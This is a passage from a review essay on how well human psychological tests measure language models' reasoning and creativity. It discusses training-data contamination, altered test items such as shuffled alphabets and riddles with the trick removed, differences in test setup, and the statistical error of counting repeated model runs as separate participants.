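In *Rationality Check!*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered items more lightly, changing the names or numbers in the Cognitive Reflection Test and two other tests of judgement. For example, the lily pads covered the lake in 24 days instead of 48. GPT-4o scored .882 on both the original and altered versions, and most of the other seven models' scores also changed little. Zhou and colleagues conclude that contamination doesn't affect their results significantly.

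The experiment is too small to rule out that the models had seen the test items. All the scores in the table are multiples of one seventeenth, so the three tests seem to have had only 17 questions between them. On the altered versions, four models got one fewer question right, one got two more and three stayed the same, so even a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. Changing 48 days to 24 in the lily-pad puzzle also leaves the method the same, because the answer is still the total minus one. The altered puzzle can therefore catch a model that recites "47 days", but not one that learned the method from a puzzle book.

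Six models in the study scored 100 per cent on the Cognitive Reflection Test, compared with 21 per cent for people. Because all six got full marks, the test can't show which of them reasons best, whether or not they have seen the questions.

### Rewording an exam

Rewording had a bigger effect in Reddy M and Karmakar's study. They took 100 MMLU questions from six subjects and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each. One was a plain paraphrase, and the other described the key people or things indirectly instead of naming them. The six models averaged 61.5 per cent on the originals, 5.1 percentage points less on the paraphrases and 7.0 points less on the indirect versions. In both law and ethics, accuracy on the indirect versions fell by 19.8 points. They conclude that much of the models' success on MMLU comes from familiar wording.

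Part of the fall may have other causes. An indirect description makes a question harder for anyone, since the reader first has to work out what it refers to, and the researchers didn't measure this effect by testing people on the new versions. GPT-4o, which wrote the indirect versions, was the only model that didn't do worse on them. Each subject had about 17 questions, so the fall in law amounts to roughly three questions per model. The paper's figures also don't quite agree, since averaging by subject instead of by model gives a fall of 11.5 points.

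The link to contamination is weaker still. The researchers say that the biggest falls came in the most contaminated areas, but their web search found the most contamination in science and mathematics, and scores on mathematics questions fell by only 5.1 points. Ethics belongs to the humanities, the least contaminated category. The study does show that some models' scores on a public exam can depend on its wording, with Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 each losing 14.6 points.

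This is only indirect evidence about psychological tests. MMLU has thousands of questions with an answer key, and because it tests knowledge, it should partly reward remembering facts. The Cognitive Reflection Test has three questions, which books and websites explain at length, so its contamination could easily be worse. For creativity tests, the study doesn't even indicate the direction of the effect, because rewording an AUT item doesn't make a remembered use less original.

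### Evidence on the creativity tests themselves

The usual source for the claim that creativity tests have leaked into training data is the 2022 study by Stevenson and colleagues. Near the end, they mention that when they gave GPT-3 the Remote Associates Test and some insight problems, its answers seemed to come word for word from journal articles or manuals. They infer that GPT-3 had probably been trained on many creativity tests.

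That is a reasonable inference, but it rests on a passing remark about one early model, with no examples or counts. The remark also concerns tests with right answers, whereas the study was about the AUT. Later papers state the finding more firmly. Qiu and Hu drop the word "seemed" and write that GPT-3 could directly replicate material from journals and manuals. Schapiro and colleagues write that leakage "has been observed with the AUT" and cite Stevenson and colleagues, who did not report leakage with that test.

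There is suggestive evidence that models have seen the DAT. GPT-5.4, the highest scorer in Schapiro and colleagues' study, included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. That is consistent with a memorised list, but the model may just tend to produce that word. Some models also score better when the prompt names the test, which suggests that they saw it in training. For the Torrance tests, the concern is mainly inferred from how much has been written about them. Their publisher sells them, so full scoring manuals are probably absent from most websites, but lists of uses for cardboard boxes are easy to find.

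A more direct check for the AUT would compare a model's lead over people on standard objects, such as a brick or a paper clip, with its lead on equally familiar objects that no published test has used. If leaked lists help, the lead should shrink on the new objects. A lead that stayed the same wouldn't rule out leakage, because a model could reuse ideas such as the Zen garden, which fits almost any container. Researchers could also take a model with a public training corpus and search the corpus for the model's answers alongside the object's name.

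### People learn from exposure too

Some researchers doubt that exposure makes a model's score unfair, since people also benefit from it. Haigh (2016), in *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim*, asked 142 online volunteers whether they had seen the test's questions before. The 51 per cent who had seen them averaged 2.36 correct answers out of 3, against 1.48 for the rest. In Stieger and Reips (2016), *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, 44 per cent of 2,272 people had seen the test or similar tasks, and they too scored higher. When people solve such puzzles quickly, psychologists may credit intuition built up through earlier practice, and Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that the same applies to language models.

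The comparison is partly fair, but psychologists don't treat exposure in people as harmless. Haigh recommends that researchers ask about it, then exclude those who have seen the questions or allow for it in the analysis. He also cites an earlier study of online workers by Jesse Chandler and colleagues, in which workers who had taken part in more studies did better on the standard test (a correlation of .79) but hardly any better on a reworded version (.04). Practice had improved their scores on familiar questions without making them more reflective. By Gulliksen's distinction, that kind of coaching damages a test.

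Practice doesn't account for all of the gap in Haigh's data. Stieger and Reips found that people who knew the test were also younger and better educated, so they might have scored higher anyway. The same standard should still apply to models, though it is harder to meet. Researchers can ask people whether they have seen the test and exclude those who have. Asking a model is not a reliable way to learn what was in its training data, and there is usually no otherwise identical model that hasn't seen the test.

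The comparison with people is stronger on creativity tests, because a person who remembers a clever use for a brick also gets the points. Defenders of the product view may say that they judge only the answers, but that doesn't meet the objection that a model may have seen the test items. A remembered answer may be excellent, but it isn't evidence of what the model can come up with itself.

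## Whether reasoning scores survive changed items

Changing the prices in the bat-and-ball problem alters the test item only slightly. Larger changes to test items have led to a long dispute over whether language models can reason by analogy, and memory is only one of several things that affect a score.

### The logic of a changed item

A score that reflects a general ability should hold when the surface of a problem changes but its demands stay the same. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested this with counterfactual tasks, its term for familiar tasks under an unfamiliar condition. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, where each column carries at nine. A model that has learned a general method of adding should manage both, while one that has learned a method that works only in base 10 should do worse in base 9. GPT-4 and three other models beat chance on most of the changed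 tasks but did worse than on the usual versions, so the researchers concluded that at least part of the models' ability did not transfer.

That conclusion is safe only if the changed version is no harder in itself than the original, which researchers can check by giving both versions to people. The test-taker also has to understand the new condition, so careful studies include a comprehension check, such as asking which letter comes after c in an invented alphabet.

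People are sensitive to surface changes too. They reason more reliably when the content of a problem supports the right inference, and Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, found that models do the same. A fall in a model's score therefore can't show on its own that the model lacks an ability, since the same argument would deny the ability to people. A more useful figure is how much further the model falls than people do:

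(model on original − model on changed) − (people on original − people on changed)

### The shuffled alphabet

The dispute began when *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) reported that GPT-3 could solve analogy problems without direct training on them. The study gave GPT-3 and 57 students letter-string problems built on six kinds of change, such as adding the next letter, replacing the last letter with its successor, or putting the letters in order. GPT-3's odds of a right answer were 1.76 times the students'. If the students had got half the problems right, GPT-3 would have got about 64 per cent right.

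GPT-3 also scored higher than the average of 40 students on digit matrices, a text version of Raven's matrices that the team invented for the study. The best student got every matrix right. GPT-3 and the students tended to do worse on the same kinds of problem, which the team saw as a sign of human-like reasoning.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that letter-string problems appear on many web pages, as the team itself had acknowledged during peer review. GPT-3 might also find the same problems hard as students do because the web has fewer worked solutions to hard problems. To test this, Hodel and West shuffled the alphabet into the order

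xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

and showed it to the test-taker with each problem. They also changed the size of the step from one letter to two. The successor problem then has four versions:

| Alphabet and step | Example | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one letter | a b c d → a b c e | i j k l → ? | i j k m |
| Ordinary, two letters | a b c d → a b c f | i j k l → ? | i j k n |
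| Shuffled, one letter | b f z t → b f z n | p d i c → ? | p d i s |
| Shuffled, two letters | x y l k → x y l b | t n j r → ? | t n j a |

With the shuffled alphabet and the larger step, GPT-3 got fewer than 10 per cent right on four of the six kinds of problem. It did about as well as before only on removing a repeated letter and on sorting, and Hodel and West noted that neither requires a letter that isn't already in the question. The 121 students who took the same problems kept doing well. Hodel and West used them only to check that the changed problems were fair. They argued that a comparison with people can't settle whether a model reasons by analogy, because adults would also beat children on these problems, and children can certainly reason by analogy.

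Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with an ordered list of symbols, and tested 263 people and three GPT models. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75 per cent right, GPT-3 49 per cent, GPT-4 45 per cent and GPT-3.5 35 per cent. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabets became less familiar and did worst with symbols.

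The harder problems combined several complications, such as a reversed target with doubled letters. With three complications, people got 26 per cent right and the best model about 20, whatever the alphabet. When scores on the original problems are this low, changing the problems can't reveal much.

Lewis and Mitchell also repeated the digit matrices. On the original problems, GPT-4 got 81 per cent right and people 72, much as Webb and colleagues had found. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the missing cell from the bottom right, where it had always been, to a random position, GPT-4 fell to 48 per cent while people rose to 77. In a separate check, GPT-4 named the missing cell's position correctly in all nine trials. Replacing the digits with symbols had little effect on either GPT-4's or people's scores. So GPT-4's accuracy depended more on the position of the missing cell than on whether the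 problems used digits or symbols.

A third task was to choose which of two stories was analogous to a given one. GPT-4 was right 18 times out of 18 when the correct story came first and 13 times out of 18 when it came second. People were right 78 per cent of the time in either order.

### Counting or analogy

By then, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier, shorter paper by Lewis and Mitchell. Their paper, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argued that the shuffled problems test something besides analogy. To find the letter two places after r in an unfamiliar order, they said, a solver has to work out each letter's position in the list, and language models are known to be bad at counting. By this argument, which relies on the distinction between performance and competence, a model could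 be capable of analogy and still fail these problems because it counts badly.

They tested the idea by giving GPT-4 the ability to write and run code. Without being told to, it used the code to look up each letter's position. In one problem, q a h v became q a h m, and the code showed that the last letter had moved from position 15 to 17 (counting from zero). GPT-4 then applied the same shift to k w b f and correctly answered k w b t.

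The team found no reliable difference between GPT-4 with code and 196 people, whereas GPT-4 without code did much worse. The version with code did as well on a new shuffled alphabet the team created, so it can't have been relying on Hodel and West's published problems. Judging from its error counts, it got 40 of 60 one-letter problems and 30 of 60 two-letter problems right. It matched people partly because they also found the two-letter problems hard.

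Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation. They argue that to continue p d i c, one only needs to see that s comes next in the list, not to know that c is the 24th letter. In their comprehension checks, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time, and the previous letter 97 per cent of the time even when the letters had moved. They add that Douglas Hofstadter, who invented letter-string analogies, meant them to avoid arithmetic.

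Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, provide evidence for both sides. They gave 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models the same five problems in the ordinary alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols. The average percentages of right answers were:

| Test-taker | Ordinary | Greek | Symbols |
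|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o scores about as well as adults on analogies in the ordinary alphabet but worse than eight-year-olds when they use symbols. Claude 3.5 could name neighbouring letters about equally well in all three lists, so difficulty looking up letters doesn't explain why it did worse on the analogies. But all four models were worse at naming the letter two places away than the neighbouring one, which supports Webb and colleagues' account of the two-letter problems.

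The reply by Webb and colleagues also changed more than whether GPT-4 could run code. They told the version without code to give only the answer, but let the version with code work through the problem step by step at length. Either difference could have produced the improvement. Testing a version that could reason at length but not run code would have separated the two.

The exchange established that GPT-3 and GPT-4, when they answered immediately, did much better on ordinary alphabets than on changed ones, and that people did not. Webb and colleagues' own experiment reproduced the failure. The failure wasn't a fixed limit of language models, because GPT-4 did far better under other conditions. It is still unclear why the early models failed. The effect of moving the gap in the digit matrices is also unresolved, since the counting explanation doesn't obviously cover it.

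### The same problems in 2026

Newer models have made part of the dispute outdated. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five recent models the shuffled-alphabet problems from Webb and colleagues' reply, 600 for each step size. GPT-5.4 got 99.2 per cent right on the one-letter problems and 97.3 on the two-letter ones. Kimi K3 got 90.5 and 85.3, and GLM-5.3 got 58.7 and 29.5. People in Webb and colleagues' study had averaged 51.5 per cent on the two-letter problems. Long and colleagues describe no code tool, so GPT-5.4 probably solved the problems without one.

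GPT-5.4 did better on the one-letter problems when it was set to reason longer, getting 89.3 per cent right at its lowest reasoning setting and ten points more at its highest. Long and colleagues ran the other four models at their developers' default settings, so some of the differences between models may be due to settings.

The near-perfect scores need to be interpreted with some care, because Long and colleagues used only one shuffled alphabet, which Hodel and West had published in 2023. A problem that was new to GPT-3 may be in the training data of a model from 2026. Exposure alone can't guarantee a high score, given how badly GLM-5.3 did, but testing the models on a new alphabet would have been an easy way to check for its effect.

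GPT-5.4's score of 97 per cent, against 51.5 for people, also depends on which answers count as right. Each problem has one expected answer, though others can be reasonable. In one sorting problem, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the solver has to change h r q a j in the same way. The expected answer puts the letters in alphabetical order (j r q a h), but swapping the second and fourth letters, which gives h a q r j, also fits the example. According to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), 38.59 per cent of the human errors that Lewis and Mitchell classified followed an alternative rule of this kind. GPT-4 with code matched the answer key on none of its 20 sequence-repair problems, but 16 of its answers followed a valid rule. A high score therefore partly measures how well a test-taker guesses which rule the researchers had in mind.

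### Riddles with the trick removed

The shuffled alphabet changes the surface of a problem and tries to keep what it demands. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *The Riddle Riddle*. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that it still looked like a riddle but no longer had a trick. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Another riddle asks how many bananas you can eat on an empty stomach (one, because after that it isn't empty), and its altered version asks about a full stomach.

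The researchers gave all 60 questions to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. A tenth model marked the answers, and it agreed closely with a human marker on a sample of 240. They also tested 100 adults at Princeton University, who each answered three riddles and three altered ones on paper with no time limit. Both groups got credit for any answer that resolved the question logically. These are the average percentages of right answers, with four of the nine models shown separately:

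| Test-taker | Real riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |
| Nine models, average | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |

Without the trick, models scored 34 points lower and people 30 points higher. Across both kinds of question, people got 65.8 per cent right and models 67.9. A single total would have made them look about equally good, even though people did worse on questions with the trick and models on those without it.

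Models and people also failed for different reasons. In 90.8 per cent of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model answered as if there were a trick when there was none. People's most common error on real riddles, at 57.6 per cent, was taking the question literally.

To test whether memory affected the scores, the researchers gave each model the first 40 per cent of every real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 43 per cent of the riddles almost exactly. Models that recalled more riddles also solved more of them (a rank correlation of .88 across the nine models). Models were more likely to solve a riddle they recalled better, but less likely to solve its twin. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of solving the twin by 0.76, which would lower a model's success rate from 51 per cent to about 44 per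 cent.

Recall predicted failure on the altered riddles, but only modestly. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 did, yet it got 86 per cent of the altered versions right, against 35 per cent for Claude. This is the best evidence that remembering a riddle doesn't force a model to get the altered version wrong.

The design favoured people on the altered questions. Each person answered a mixture of real and altered riddles in one sitting, and could notice that some had no trick. Each model met every question in a separate conversation, with nothing to suggest that a plain answer might be wanted. Asking "How is this possible?" about something ordinary also implies that there is a puzzle. This doesn't excuse answers that ignore what the question states, but some errors may come from misjudging what the asker wanted rather than from failures of reasoning.

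Fascendini and colleagues report that no model answered in extended-reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem at length before answering. They switched this mode off only for Qwen, because its answers took too long, and left the other models at their default settings. Google's Gemini Pro models reason by default, so the report may be wrong about Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If so, reasoning may have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the older Gemini 2.5 Pro still got only 47 per cent of the altered riddles right. No one seems to have published a rerun of the riddles with extended reasoning. Until someone does, the study shows how models respond when they answer quickly, though many people now use them in a slower mode.

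*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews similar results for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. In these studies, small changes of wording sharply lowered models' scores. Models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini solved many of the standard problems, but small changes still easily disrupted their performance. Those models date from 2024, and the analogy results are a reason not to assume that newer ones are as easily disrupted.

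### Tests from neuropsychology

Clinicians use neuropsychological tests to measure particular mental functions, for example in patients with schizophrenia. These tests have to be adapted for language models, which can change what they measure. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave ten models adapted versions of Raven's matrices, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, and a test of spatial working memory.

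In the card test, the player matches cards by colour, shape or number without being told which, and the rule changes without warning after five correct matches in a row. The score for each rule is 5 divided by the number of cards the player needed to complete it, so a player who needed eight cards scores .625. In the working-memory test, the player opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens, and loses points for reopening a box that can't contain one.

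A person has to remember which boxes are empty. A model has no memory between turns except the text in front of it, so the researchers gave it a record of every earlier move. They argue that the test still measures the ability to use information, but no longer the ability to retain it. Their 11 human participants averaged .90 without the record and .98 with it, so for people the test is mostly about remembering. For models, the same test became one of reading a long record and drawing the right conclusion.

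Models also had much more trouble with pictures than with text. GPT-5's working-memory score rose from .63 to .99 when a text description accompanied the picture, although the text added no new information. People did better with pictures on Raven's matrices, getting about 81 per cent right, compared with 44 per cent on the text version. The size of that gap is uncertain because the 81 per cent comes from another study and only nine people took the text version. Still, a claim that models match people on this test would depend heavily on whether the comparison used text or pictures.

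Scores also depended on the form of the answer. Some models were given the same text matrices in two formats, first choosing from eight options and then writing the answer themselves. Grok 4 Fast scored .69 with options and .56 without them, Claude Sonnet 4 scored .56 and .39, and GPT-5 scored .54 and .61. GPT-5 therefore ranked last of the three with options and first without them.

On the multiple-choice text matrices, the models whose extended reasoning the researchers could switch off did better without it, apparently because long deliberation made the wrong options more likely to mislead them. Extended reasoning therefore might not help the models in the riddle study either.

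Scores varied even when the test was unchanged. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged .41 over three identical runs of the easy picture version of the working-memory test, with a standard deviation of .38. A drop after items are changed is meaningful only if it is larger than this kind of variation.

### Matching people's answers across 258 experiments

All these studies test whether models answer correctly, whereas *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they answer as people do. With more than 30 laboratories, the team converted 258 published experiments from 100 papers into one format so that both people and models could take them. Many of the experiments have no right answer, such as judging how much blame each person deserves when several contributed to an accident. The team ran 50 models ten times on every question and compared the models' average answers with people's.

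The main measure is R², the squared correlation between people's average answers and the model's. The best models reached .59 on text, .58 on pictures and .43 on video. Two random halves of the human participants agreed at .92 to .95 after a correction for sample size. Larger models came closer to people, but progress over two years was much slower than on mathematics and programming benchmarks.

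Errors in converting the experiments might have caused the gap. To check, the team reran 15 of them with 521 new participants. The new answers matched the original human averages at .84, compared with .62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, so conversion errors are unlikely to explain most of the gap. Models might also disagree with people because they reason better. Only 11 of the experiments had reported accuracy. On those, people averaged 79 per cent and Gemini 73, which is no sign that Gemini reasons better than people, but 11 experiments are too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

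R² measures whether a model's answers rise and fall with people's, not whether they agree. If people rate three offenders' blame at 20, 40 and 60 out of 100, a model that answers 70, 80 and 90 gets a perfect R² of 1. The team therefore also compared the whole spread of answers, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The best models scored .10 on text, about twice the difference between two halves of the human sample, and .25 on video, more than three times the human figure.

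The finding most relevant to changed items is that the same model could match people almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another on the same topic, sometimes within a single paper. A match in one study of moral judgement, for example, gives little reason to expect a match in the next. The team thinks the design of the particular experiment would predict the fit better than its topic does. Recognition of the original study doesn't seem to explain the variation. Gemini 3.1 Pro could name the source paper from the materials in 29 of 175 cases, and its fit was not reliably better when its guess was closer to the true title.

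### ARC-AGI-3 and the setup around the model

ARC-AGI-3 was made for comparing people and machines, so it avoids some of the problems of converting a human test. It consists of small puzzle games without instructions, and players have to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so solving every game with too many actions doesn't earn full marks. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026 with the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1 per cent.

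In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the result, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted it in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The same model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. A setup is the software that shows the model each screen of the game, determines what it can see of its earlier moves, and passes its choices back.

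Both runs used the same games and the same model, so the 30-point gap must reflect how much of its ability the model could use in each setup, not a difference in the ability itself. By Firestone's argument about fair comparisons, the adapted setup has a good claim to be the better measure of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do, because people took the test through screens and controls that suit people. The standard setup measures how well a model does without special arrangements, and it is the fairer basis for comparing developers.

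On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3 per cent was below the 79 per cent that Mowshowitz gives for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Comparing Astra's 100 per cent with Fable's 79 would reverse that order, because Astra's 100 came from an adapted setup. An ARC-AGI-3 score is therefore incomplete without a description of the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra matches people on the test with the adapted setup but not with the standard one.

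## Whether a model counts as one test-taker or many

An ARC-AGI-3 score describes one model in one setup, but creativity researchers usually run a model dozens or hundreds of times, treat each run as a participant and compare the runs with a group of people. In their study of uses for a shoe and a fork, Domanti and colleagues call their 81 separate chats "ChatGPT-4o participants". The chats differ only because the model picks its words partly at random, whereas the study's 81 students differ in what they know, how they think and how much they care about the task.

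The closest human equivalent to the 81 chats would be one student who took the test 81 times and forgot it after each attempt. The results would show how consistent that student is, but nothing about other students.

### Repeated runs and error bars

Zhicheng Lin, in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes the unit of observation, which is a single answer, from the experimental unit, which is the smallest thing that researchers sample or manipulate independently. If the question is about models in general, the experimental unit is the model, however many answers each one gives. Counting each answer as a separate participant is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives an example from network engineering, in which a million data packets from a single run are one experimental unit "observed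 a million times".

Suppose researchers want to know whether language models are more original than people. They test 500 people, who average 2.50 on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.5. They also run five models 100 times each, and the models average 2.60. The standard deviation is 0.3 across the five models' averages and 0.1 across runs of the same model. The standard error measures how much an average would vary if the study were repeated with new samples.

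| | 500 runs counted as 500 participants | Five models counted as five participants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the models' average | 0.014 | 0.134 |
| Standard error of the gap between models and people | 0.026 | 0.136 |
| Gap (0.10) divided by its standard error | 3.8 | 0.7 |

A difference usually counts as statistically significant when it is at least about twice its standard error. The models' lead over people looks secure if each run counts as a separate test-taker, but if each model counts as one, a different set of five models could easily have scored lower than people.

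Survey statisticians have a formula for this, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to rankings of models. With n answers per model, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor of

1 + ρ(n − 1)

where ρ is the share of the variance that lies between models. In the example, ρ is .09/.10, or .9, and the factor is about 90. The 500 answers therefore carry as much information about models in general as five or six independent ones. Running each model 1,000 times would cut the mistaken standard error to 0.004 and leave the correct one at 0.134.

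If researchers only want to know how ChatGPT-4o does with one prompt, the runs are the proper unit of analysis and the narrow error bars are appropriate. Domanti and colleagues' result is limited to this question. Their chats varied so little that a gap of about 0.03 between ChatGPT-4o and the less creative students just reached significance (*p* = .048), and the gap may not hold for any other model.

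Low variation between runs also inflates effect sizes, which express a gap in standard deviations. Haase and colleagues found that the average DAT score fell by 2.41 standard deviations from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-4o in 2025. But the standard deviation was only about 3 points across runs, compared with 6.4 across people. Measured in human standard deviations, the fall is about 1.1.

### Averages, spread and the best performers

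People's scores usually vary much more than one model's scores across runs, so the winner can depend on whether researchers compare averages or top scores. Suppose people's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while a model's runs average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average run beats 69 per cent of people, but the best of 100 people will typically score about 2.5 and the best of 100 runs only about 1.25. Several published comparisons found roughly this pattern, with the model ahead on average but behind the best people.

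The scores of Domanti and colleagues' chats had a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.08 within each half of the students. Part of this difference arises because each chat's score averaged nearly three times as many ideas as a student's. If the ratings were independent, that alone would make the chats' standard deviation about 1.7 times smaller. It was about 2.7 times smaller, so averaging doesn't explain the whole difference.

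Comparing the best performers still scores each participant separately. Someone who wants a hundred different ideas also needs to know how much the participants' ideas overlap, which neither the average nor the top score measures.

### How much one model repeats itself

Some top-scoring models repeat themselves across DAT lists. In Schapiro and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 put "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists and used only 98 different words in 400. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranked fifth of 55, used "justice" in all 40 lists. Cohere's Command R+ ranked 14th with 351 different words, so high scores don't require this much repetition. Schapiro and colleagues therefore distinguish point creativity, the ability to give one response that connects distant ideas, from distributional creativity, the ability to keep giving different responses.

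They traced some of the repetition to instruction tuning, the further training that turns a program for continuing text into a chatbot that follows requests. Across five models, the tuned versions averaged 81.4 on the DAT and the untuned ones 77.4, but the number of different words in 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. The drop in variety is the firmer finding because it occurred in all five models. Much of the increase in the average score came from Google's Gemma 2, which gained 12 points, while another model lost three.

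Two of the tuned models hardly varied their answers. Llama 3.2 3B used 13 different words in 40 lists, and Mistral 7B used 15. Mistral 7B included "apple" in every list, and Schapiro and colleagues report its average score as 81.20 with a standard error of 0.01. The standard error is this small because the model gave nearly the same list each time, not because its creativity was measured precisely, so the many runs amount to little more than one.

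Repetition also affects originality when testers define it as rarity. Suppose the DAT, which doesn't score rarity, used the rule that Olson and colleagues applied to the AUT, and that none of 200 people wrote "quasar". If researchers add one GPT-5.4 list to the pool, the word appears in 0.5 per cent of lists and earns the full three points. If they add all 40 lists, it appears in 16 per cent and earns no points. GPT-5.4's originality score therefore depends on whether it counts as one test-taker or 40.

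Sarnoff Mednick, who developed the Remote Associates Test, thought that uncreative people have a few strong, stereotyped associations. But he thought someone with fixed associations can still be creative if those associations are unusual for the population. A person who always says "quasar" could be creative in this sense, as long as other people don't say it too.

### Sameness across models

If each model repeated itself but differed from the others, users could get variety by switching between them. Wenger and Kenett (2025) tested this in *We're Different, We're the Same* with 102 people from Prolific and seven models from different developers. Each took the AUT, the DAT and Forward Flow, in which the test-taker writes a chain of words, each prompted by the one before. The models scored slightly higher than people on the AUT, clearly higher on the DAT, and lower on Forward Flow.

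Wenger and Kenett then measured the semantic distance between different test-takers' whole lists of uses for the same object. On the AUT, the average distance was .738 between people and .459 between models. The models were also more alike on the other two tests. Longer answers tend to look more similar by this measure, so they also compared only the one-word uses. The distances rose to .850 for people and .708 for models, which roughly halved the gap.

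The paper's statistical tests, with *p*-values as small as 10⁻⁸⁰, exaggerate how certain this is because they treat every pair of lists as an independent observation, although each model belongs to six pairs for every object. The difference is large and consistent, but the sample is only seven models.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported more broadly that models repeat themselves, and that different models give similar answers, when responding to open-ended requests from real chatbot users. Schapiro and colleagues estimate from its published figures that two answers by the same model to the same question have an average cosine similarity of .77 to .89, depending on the model.

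Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that such figures are hard to interpret without a good baseline. The 2025 paper had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, but answers to the same request resemble each other just because they are about the same subject. When Schaeffer and colleagues took answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs still passed the similarity threshold of .8 that the 2025 paper had treated as convergence. They also re-examined that paper's main example, a request for a metaphor about time. It had described the answers as falling into two clusters, but they found one dominant comparison and many rare ones. Some excess similarity remained even against the stricter baseline.

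The objection has less force against Wenger and Kenett, whose baseline was people answering the same questions. It also doesn't explain why models' answers would become more similar over time. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave the AUT to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between lists from different developers' models fell from about .50 for the earliest models to below .40 for the latest. On the open-ended requests from the 2025 paper, the distance fell only from about .34 to just above .32.

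Patel and colleagues conclude that models are becoming less creative, but models can grow more alike while each one's ideas get better. They collected only one response per model for each prompt and didn't control for length. If newer models give longer descriptions of the uses they propose, that could account for some of the measured decline.

### The ideas that models leave out

Human variety would matter less if the extra ideas were bad. Moon, Johnson and colleagues tested this in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026), using the AUT, college admissions essays and advice about a personal dilemma. For the AUT, they took 481 human-written lists of uses for a brick or a knife and had GPT-5-mini write 481 lists with matching numbers of uses. They pooled equal samples of both, used a program to group the uses by meaning, and scored each use by how far it lay from the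 dense groups and how poorly it fitted any single group. Most uses for a brick involve building something or weighing something down. Grinding the brick up to make dye is far from both, and stacking bricks for "extreme Jenga" falls between groups.

People's lists scored about 1.3 standard deviations higher than GPT-5-mini's. When the team compared people's lists for the brick with one list from each of 66 different models, people still scored 1.5 standard deviations higher.

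The team scored each human list against a panel of AI lists alone to judge the quality of the ideas that models miss. Including other people's lists would have made an idea look familiar when many people had it, even if models never did. On the AUT, human raters found lists that were further from GPT-5-mini's no more or less original. Lists that were further from those of the 66 models were rated slightly more original. So for the AUT, "good" in the paper's title means rated at least as original as other human ideas. Raters didn't score the usefulness of the AUT ideas, but they did score the quality of the advice, which was unrelated to its distance from GPT-5-mini's answers.

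The team also compared these distances with originality scores from the automatic scorer CLAUS. In the pooled set, people whose lists were further from the common ideas got higher scores, but for GPT-5-mini the relationship was slightly negative. A high score for one of GPT-5-mini's lists is therefore no reason to think the list adds anything to the pool.

### Prompt, temperature and persona

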